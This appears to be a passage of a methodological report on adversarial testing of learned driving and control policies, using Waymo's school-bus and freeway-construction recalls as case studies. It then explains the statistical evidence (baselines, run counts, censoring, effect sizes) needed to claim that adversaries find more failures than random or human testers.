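American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo reported the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no known problems until a release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car moved on. The report doesn't specify whether the predictor was a neural network, or which tests the release had passed.

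Waymo detected the first known case through on-road monitoring on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. In October, its engineers noticed that these events had become more frequent and traced the cause. They updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions, while Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

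When NHTSA opened its investigation, it noted that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. Those first 100 million miles provided almost no evidence about a fault introduced in a later software release.

The school-bus failure is also a poor example of one that only an adversary could find, because an ordinary scripted test repeated for every release could plausibly have caught it. Between mid-September and mid-November, the fleet would have driven about 17 million miles, or about 1.4 million miles per citation. If the cars met a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, they would have met about 1,700, and 12 citations would mean a failure in about one encounter out of 140. At that rate, a tester who ran a school-bus scenario 425 times with realistic variations would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault. The 10,000 miles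 is a guess, and citations undercount the failures.

After the update, the school district in Austin reported another illegal pass on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a further pass on 12 January 2026 that had a different cause. The car stopped correctly and prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. A test of the driving policy alone would not have found this failure, because a person made the mistake.

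### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. According to The Washington Times (2026), they passed signs for closed ramps near Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. A company safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix cases on 20 April, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

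The first of these causes would be hard to find by testing one hazard at a time. A car might stay outside a line of cones on an empty freeway but drive between them to avoid another hazard. An adversary that controlled both the traffic and the cones might find that combination, but so might random testing that varied both.

On 16 June, Waymo began updating the software to detect and avoid construction zones (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026), but cars kept entering them. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the company stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Later that month, Waymo announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway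 lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The company said that the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions and that it was still working on a remedy (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

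These reports don't establish whether the autumn cases had the same cause as the spring ones. Either way, a failure that looks the same from outside remained after the first update, much as KataGo was still vulnerable to new ring attacks after retraining. A team can check for this before release by searching for new failures in the repaired version, instead of only replaying the known ones.

### Incidents and rates

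The 13 construction-zone entries in the spring happened on only three days, and on two of those days several cars made what looks like the same mistake. Cars with identical software tend to fail in the same way at the same construction zone. Counting each entry separately would overstate the number of weaknesses, just as counting every crash does when an adversary repeats one attack.

Recalls also record only the faults that testing missed. If a company's tests caught 99 of 100 faults before release, the public would see only the one they missed and could not tell how well the tests had worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another Waymo recall, in May 2026, for cars that slowed down but didn't stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. The number of such recalls grows with the miles driven and with how closely a company monitors its cars, as well as with the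 number of faults.

A single severe incident also doesn't show that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. Cruise's estimate for that one fault is equivalent to 1 to 10 collisions with a risk of serious injury per 100 million miles. RAND's benchmark for American drivers was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, from all causes. The two figures measure different things, and Cruise's excludes its cars' other faults, so the comparison can't establish whether its cars or human drivers were safer. It does show that a fault serious enough to ground a fleet can account for only a small part of the fleet's total risk.

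Human drivers also break the school-bus law. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus. A fair comparison would need the share of school-bus encounters in which Waymo's cars and human drivers each failed to stop, on similar roads and at similar times of day. The total of 100 million miles does not give those shares.

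## What a claim of significant advantage must show

The claim that adversarial testing finds "significantly more failures" can mean several things, and an experiment may support only one of them. The table lists four versions, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Missed failure: the adversary found a failure that earlier tests had missed | One valid failure that recurs when rerun, and a record of what the earlier tests covered |
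| Faster than random: it finds failures sooner than random testing | Random tests of the same policy under the same limits and oracle, many runs of each method, and a budget that includes the adversary's training |
| Better than people: it finds more valid, distinct failures than skilled testers with the same resources | Skilled testers with equal time and computing, and a count of failures by cause |
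| Safer in use: using it makes the deployed controller safer | After repairs, a lower failure rate in the operating distribution than the same effort on other tests would have achieved |

The easiest claim to show is that adversarial testing found a failure that ordinary testing missed, because the two methods don't need equal budgets. KataGo's weakness against rings of stones is such a failure, no matter how much computing the attack used. But finding a new failure is little evidence that the method is better, since another thousand hours of random driving will often find one too.

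Safety in use is much harder to show, partly because retraining can fix some failures and cause others. When Kang and colleagues retrained their walking robot on crashes found by MDPFuzz, its failures from the same 1,000 starting conditions fell from 16 to 13. About nine of the 13 were new, so the retraining fixed about 12 failures and caused about nine. If retraining were equally likely to fix a failure or cause one, a split at least this uneven would occur about two times in three. Detecting a real improvement of this size with 80 percent probability would take about 18,000 starting conditions. Because extra training of any kind might help, a study also needs a comparison policy retrained on failures from ordinary tests. Kang and colleagues included one.

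### Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose a team wants to know whether an adversary is better than both random testing and the team's own engineers at finding faults in the car follower. All three methods should test the same frozen policy, draw on the same scenarios and use the same oracle. If the adversary's lead car can brake hard at any moment, the lead cars in the random tests and the engineers' scripts must be able to do so too. The MORLOT replication found that one collision-detector setting had produced the whole advantage, which shows how much the oracle matters.

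The budget should cover everything each method uses, including training, tuning and staff time. If two engineers spend a week each building and tuning the adversary, the people writing scenarios by hand should also get two person-weeks. If the team tries 20 reward functions and only one produces crashes, the budget and the report should also include the other 19.

The team should record both the number of tests and the hours. Mazouni and colleagues point out that results from a fixed number of hours depend on the hardware. Testing speed can vary even when the hardware and software stay the same. In *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, Zhang, Malmain and colleagues repeated 23-hour runs of a fuzzer for ordinary software. On one program, the fastest run completed about 21 times as many tests as the slowest.

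Fuzzing researchers have worked on fair comparisons for longer than people who test learned policies, and they have documented how comparisons go wrong. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined 32 papers and found a problem with every evaluation. They then compared a popular fuzzer, AFL, with a newer version, AFLFast, and showed that several ordinary choices could change the result:

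- **Starting material.** On one program, AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs when it started from an empty file. From a small set of sample files it found 24, and AFL found 23. For a learned policy, the equivalent is the initial pool of scenarios or the training log, and every method should have access to it.
- **Length of the run.** On the same program, AFL was significantly ahead after 6 hours and behind after 24. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) likewise found that the results of one-hour runs did not agree strongly with those of 23-hour runs. A graph of failures over time shows such a reversal, and a final total hides it.
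- **Choice of targets.** AFLFast generally did better on one family of programs but had no significant advantage on two image-processing programs.

The last result is a reason to test several policies, preferably on several tasks. Twenty runs against one policy show how the methods compare on that policy, but not whether the result holds for other policies. It also helps to tune the adversary on some policies and evaluate it on others, because otherwise the tuning may fit the quirks of the policies in the experiment. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars et al., 2024) lists a similar guideline for fuzzing.

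A claim of significant advantage must at least include a comparison with random testing. *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) describes an award-winning 2009 paper that used an evolutionary search to repair software bugs but did not compare it with random search. The search began with 40 random candidates. In half of the cases, it needed 41 candidates or fewer on average, so it was typically finding the repair among the random ones, before any evolution had happened.

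A fair comparison also has to count weaknesses, not just crashes. Klees and colleagues checked 57,142 crashing inputs that a standard method had labelled unique. They applied the program's later bug fixes one at a time and recorded which crashes each fix removed. Together, nine fixes removed all of them. Counting this way is harder with a neural network because retraining changes many behaviours at once, so a crash may disappear for an unrelated reason.

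### Time to the first failure

Many studies measure how long a method takes to find its first failure. Software testers call the number of tests this takes the F-measure and the running time the F-time, as in *VPP-ART* (2021), a study of ways to spread random tests evenly. A method can't improve either measure by finding the same kind of failure repeatedly. But neither counts anything after the first failure, so they can't support a claim that a method finds more kinds of failure.

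The time to the first failure varies a great deal from run to run. If each random test has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the first failure takes 1,000 tests on average, with a standard deviation of almost 1,000. Arcuri and Briand imagine three runs that take 24, 2 and 274 tests. Their average is 100, though none of the runs is close to that.

The method with the lower average can also be slower in most runs. Suppose an adversary always finds its first failure on test 850, counting those used in training, while random testing takes 1,000 tests on average. Random testing will be faster in about 57 percent of runs, because a few very long runs pull its average up. A team with time for 900 tests should choose the adversary, which is certain to find a failure by then, but a team with time for only 500 should choose random testing, because it has a 39 percent chance of finding one and the adversary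 has none.

#### Runs that end without a failure

A run that reaches its limit without a failure still shows that the first failure would have taken longer than the limit. Statisticians call such a result censored. Suppose five runs have a limit of 2,500 episodes each. Three have their first crash after 200, 400 and 900 episodes, and the other two are censored because they reach the limit without a crash.

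Averaging only the successful runs gives 500 episodes, which makes the method look much faster than it is. The average waiting times in the 2020 car-following study may have this fault. Counting the two unsuccessful runs as 2,500 episodes each raises the average to 1,300, which is still too low. If crashes occurred at a constant rate, the best estimate would be the total number of episodes divided by the number of crashes, 6,500/3, or about 2,170. But a learning adversary's crash rate changes as it trains, so this estimate is also unreliable. The median is 900 however long the two unsuccessful runs would have taken to find a crash. The clearest way to report these results is to say that three of five runs found a crash within 2,500 episodes, with a median of 900.

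Arcuri and Briand recommend comparing two methods first by the share of runs that succeed within the limit. The appropriate test is Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide the successes at least this unevenly. If an adversary succeeds in all five of its runs and random testing in two out of five, that probability is about 17 percent. With 20 out of 20 against eight out of 20, it is less than 0.01 percent. The same data can also show how many runs had succeeded by half the limit, without further runs.

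If the success rates are similar, Arcuri and Briand suggest comparing the times of the successful runs. This can mislead, because a method that succeeds only by chance early in a run will have short times. When all runs have the same time limit, it is safer to include the unsuccessful runs and rank them as tied for last. When the limits differ, the team can use survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for trials that end while some patients are still alive.

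### Twenty failures against thirty

Suppose one method finds 20 failures in 2,000 independent tests and another finds 30 in 2,000. The second found 50 percent more, but chance could easily explain the difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Here it is about 0.15 by the usual test for two proportions and about 0.20 by Fisher's exact test. Neither is below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

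The odds ratio measures the size of the difference. It divides the odds of failure under one method by the odds under the other:

(30/1,970) / (20/1,980) ≈ 1.5.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 2.7, so the data are consistent with anything from a small disadvantage to a large advantage. They don't show that the methods are equally good. If twice as many tests produced failures in the same proportions, 40 against 60, the p-value would fall to about 0.04.

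### Why the run is the unit

The calculation above applies when the outcome of one test has no effect on the next, as in random testing. An adversary that finds a crash on test 300 may repeat it for the next 1,700 tests. Those crashes all depend on one discovery, so they are not 1,700 separate pieces of evidence that the method works.

Suppose a team runs an adversary and random testing five times each, with 2,000 tests per run. Random testing finds 20 failures in every run, or 100 in total. The adversary finds 150 in one run and none in the other four. An engineer who ran the adversary once would have an 80 percent chance of finding nothing, so the analysis should count each run as one observation, giving five per method. Treating all 10,000 tests per method as independent would give p ≈ 0.0015, which overstates the evidence for the adversary.

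Five pairs of results are very few. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common test for paired results, ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether the larger ones favour one method. If the methods are equally good, each pair is equally likely to favour either. The chance that all five favour the adversary is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, and the chance that all five favour random testing is the same. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, however large the differences are. With six pairs, it is 0.031. A common approximation intended for larger samples gives a minimum of 0.043 for five pairs, so a paper should state which version of the test it used.

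Kang and colleagues used this test with five runs per task and reported significant differences. They presumably combined the three tasks, which gives 15 pairs. If so, the result applies to the three tasks together and can't establish a difference on any one of them.

The usual test for unpaired runs is the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the runs from both methods together. With five runs per method, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. With three it is 0.10, so the three CARLA runs per method in the MDPFuzz replication could not have produced a significant result on their own. The replication has stronger evidence across its seven tasks, where the simpler fuzzer beat random testing on six and tied on one. A sign test leaves out the tie, and six wins out of six give p ≈ 0.03.

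A high p-value does not prove that two methods are equal, but it is more informative when a study has many runs. Giamattei and colleagues made 20 runs per method on each route and found p-values of 1.00, 0.86 and 1.00 for the difference between MORLOT and random testing in the number of requirements violated. The averages were also nearly equal. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that any real difference was small.

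### Effect size

With enough runs, almost any two methods will show a statistically significant difference, because they are very unlikely to perform exactly alike. Arcuri and Briand therefore ask researchers to always report an effect size, which measures how large the difference is. They recommend the statistic Â₁₂, the probability that a run of one method scores higher than a run of the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither method has an advantage.

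For example, suppose an adversary's five runs find 3, 9, 12, 14 and 20 failures, and five random runs find 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The adversarial run finds more failures in 19 of the 25 possible pairings of an adversarial run with a random one, so Â₁₂ is 19/25, or 0.76. That would be a useful advantage if it were real, but the U test gives p ≈ 0.22, so five runs of each are too few to establish it.

When each run either finds a failure or doesn't, the odds ratio serves the same purpose. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) uses it this way and adds 0.5 to each count to avoid dividing by zero when a method has no successes or no failures. For five successes out of five against two out of five, the adjusted odds ratio is about 15, but the p-value for the same data was 0.17, so even a large effect size needs a confidence interval.

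Neither statistic shows whether the difference matters in practice. If one method finds 1,001 failures in every run and its rival finds 1,000, Â₁₂ is 1. *Evolution of statistical analysis in empirical software engineering research* (2017) argues that effect size is only a first step towards practical significance, which also depends on the user's circumstances. If an adversary reliably finds its first crash in four hours instead of five, but takes an engineer 80 hours to build, it needs 80 test campaigns to save as many hours as it took to build, and more to break even if an engineer's hour costs more than a computer's. An adversary that found a fatal weakness no other method could find might be worth building for a single campaign.

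Engineers and researchers also need different standards of proof. An engineer has to test the software somehow, so if two methods cost the same, Arcuri and Briand recommend using the one that performed better, even if p is above 0.05. A researcher who writes that a method finds "significantly more" failures needs stronger evidence, because the claim is general and readers may spend money because of it.

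### How many runs are enough

Arcuri and Briand ask for at least 1,000 runs of each method on each problem, or an explanation of why that was impossible. That many runs is easy when each takes seconds, but Giamattei and colleagues' replication took 720 hours with 20 runs of each method per route. At that rate, 1,000 runs of each method per route would have taken 36,000 hours, or about four years on one machine.

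Fuzzing guidelines are more modest. Klees and colleagues used 30 runs. According to Schloegel and colleagues, the later recommendation is at least ten programs and ten runs of at least 12 hours each, and preferably double those numbers. But in Schloegel and colleagues' review of 150 papers, as cited by Zhang and colleagues, over 60 percent had no statistical analysis and 55 percent used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment. Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce eight papers and could not fully support the claims they tested.

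Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs each method needs. It amounts to

n ≈ 1.80 / (A − ½)²,

where A is the true probability that a run of the better method beats a run of the other. The constant 1.80 allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 5 percent chance of missing a real difference. The formula is an approximation for ten runs or more.

In the five-run example, A was 0.76, which requires about 27 runs. On CARLA, roughly one MDPFuzz run in five would find fewer crashes than an average random run, so A is about 0.8. The formula then gives 20 runs, but Kang and colleagues had five.

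To plan an experiment in advance, a team can estimate A from the expected improvement P and the standard deviation between runs, CV, both as fractions of the mean:

A = Φ(P / (√2 · CV)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. If the standard deviation is 40 percent of the mean, detecting a 50 percent improvement takes about 19 runs per method, a 20 percent improvement about 95, and a 10 percent improvement about 365. Four of the five fuzzers in Kang and colleagues' benchmark varied by more than 40 percent on CARLA. Small improvements on slow simulators are therefore nearly impossible to establish, and a paper that reports one from a handful of runs deserves little weight.

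Even 20 runs per fuzzer may be too few to rank fuzzers that perform similarly. Zhang and colleagues collected nine past experiments that compared the same 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs, each with about 20 runs per fuzzer, and ranked the fuzzers on each program by how much of its code they reached. Only one program had the same ranking in all nine experiments. In one case, the fuzzer that ranked second in one experiment ranked ninth in another.

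#### Comparing many methods

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Comparing six methods in pairs takes 15 comparisons. If all six methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, at least one comparison would reach p below 0.05 about 54 percent of the time. To counter this, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.0033. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends correcting for multiple comparisons. Arcuri and Briand advise against Bonferroni because it tempts researchers to reduce the number of comparisons by leaving out methods that did badly. They prefer publishing every p-value and letting readers decide whether to apply a correction. Either approach works only if the paper reports every method the team tried.

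Picking the best of five fuzzers after an experiment also exaggerates its lead, because the winner probably had some luck. A new experiment comparing only that fuzzer with random testing would give a fairer estimate.

### Adversaries against human testers

To show that an adversary is better than people, a study would have to treat human testers as carefully as the algorithm. One design would give ten experienced testers 40 hours each with the simulator, and give ten other engineers 40 hours each to set up and run an adversary. Both groups would have the same computing power, and the testers could write scripts that vary their scenarios automatically. Judges who didn't know which group had found a failure would check whether it was valid and sort the failures by cause. The unit of analysis would be the person, because one gifted tester could find most of the failures.

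Of the experiments in the table below, Shi and colleagues' attack on a four-legged robot included the most explicit comparison with humans. Three of 100 volunteers made the robot fall, which puts the success rate for such people between about 1 and 9 percent. But each volunteer had only five minutes, too little time to study the robot at length or write a program to push it. The comparison also measured only whether the robot fell, not how many different weaknesses the volunteers and the attack each found.

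In Go, people had years to find KataGo's weakness to rings of stones, but they had no particular reason to look for it, and nobody measured their effort. The researchers' own hand-written attacks are a better baseline, but that comparison did not use equal budgets either.

The manual tests in the 2020 car-following study were far shorter than the adversarial ones and included much less hard braking. They therefore can't show whether the engineers would have found the imitation follower's weakness if they'd had more time and known that frequent hard braking was allowed.

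People can also direct an automated search. Lin and colleagues' method, for example, starts with the conditions that a person expects to be hardest. A comparison of human testing alone with automated search alone would leave out this combination, which may be what an engineering team would use.

### The main experiments against the criteria

None of the experiments in the table meets every condition. Giamattei and colleagues' deep Q-network study has the best design for testing whether a method is faster than random testing. It used one oracle and 20 runs per route, and all of the learning took place within the four hours, but it tested only one policy. Mazouni and colleagues covered more tasks with fewer runs. The failure-predictor studies show much larger gains, but only if the work of producing the training log isn't counted.

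| Experiment | Random baseline | Adversary's learning in the budget | Runs and targets | Human comparison | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuutti and colleagues, car following | None | Yes, but far more episodes than the manual test | 5 runs per speed range, 2 policies | 10 hours of scripted tests | Missed failure |
| Uesato and colleagues, failure predictor | Yes | No, training log not counted | 5 policies on each of 2 tasks | None | Faster than random, given a log |
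| Xu and colleagues, world model | Yes | No, log and model training not counted | 10 runs on each of 3 tasks | None | More failures per test than random, given a log |
| Wang and colleagues, KataGo | None | Reported, but not matched | 1 program, in several versions | Hand-written attacks, no equal budget | Missed failure |
| Shi and colleagues, four-legged robot | For the simpler policy only | No | 2 learned policies | 100 volunteers, 5 minutes each | Missed failure |
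| Giamattei and colleagues, deep Q-network | Yes | Yes | 20 runs on each of 3 routes, 1 policy | None | More collisions than random on 2 of 3 routes |
| Mazouni and colleagues, simpler fuzzer | Yes | Yes | 3 to 5 runs on each of 7 tasks | None | More failures than random on 6 of 7 tasks |
| Kang and colleagues, MDPFuzz | Yes | Yes | 5 runs on each of 3 tasks | None | More crashes than random over the 3 tasks combined, but not more kinds |
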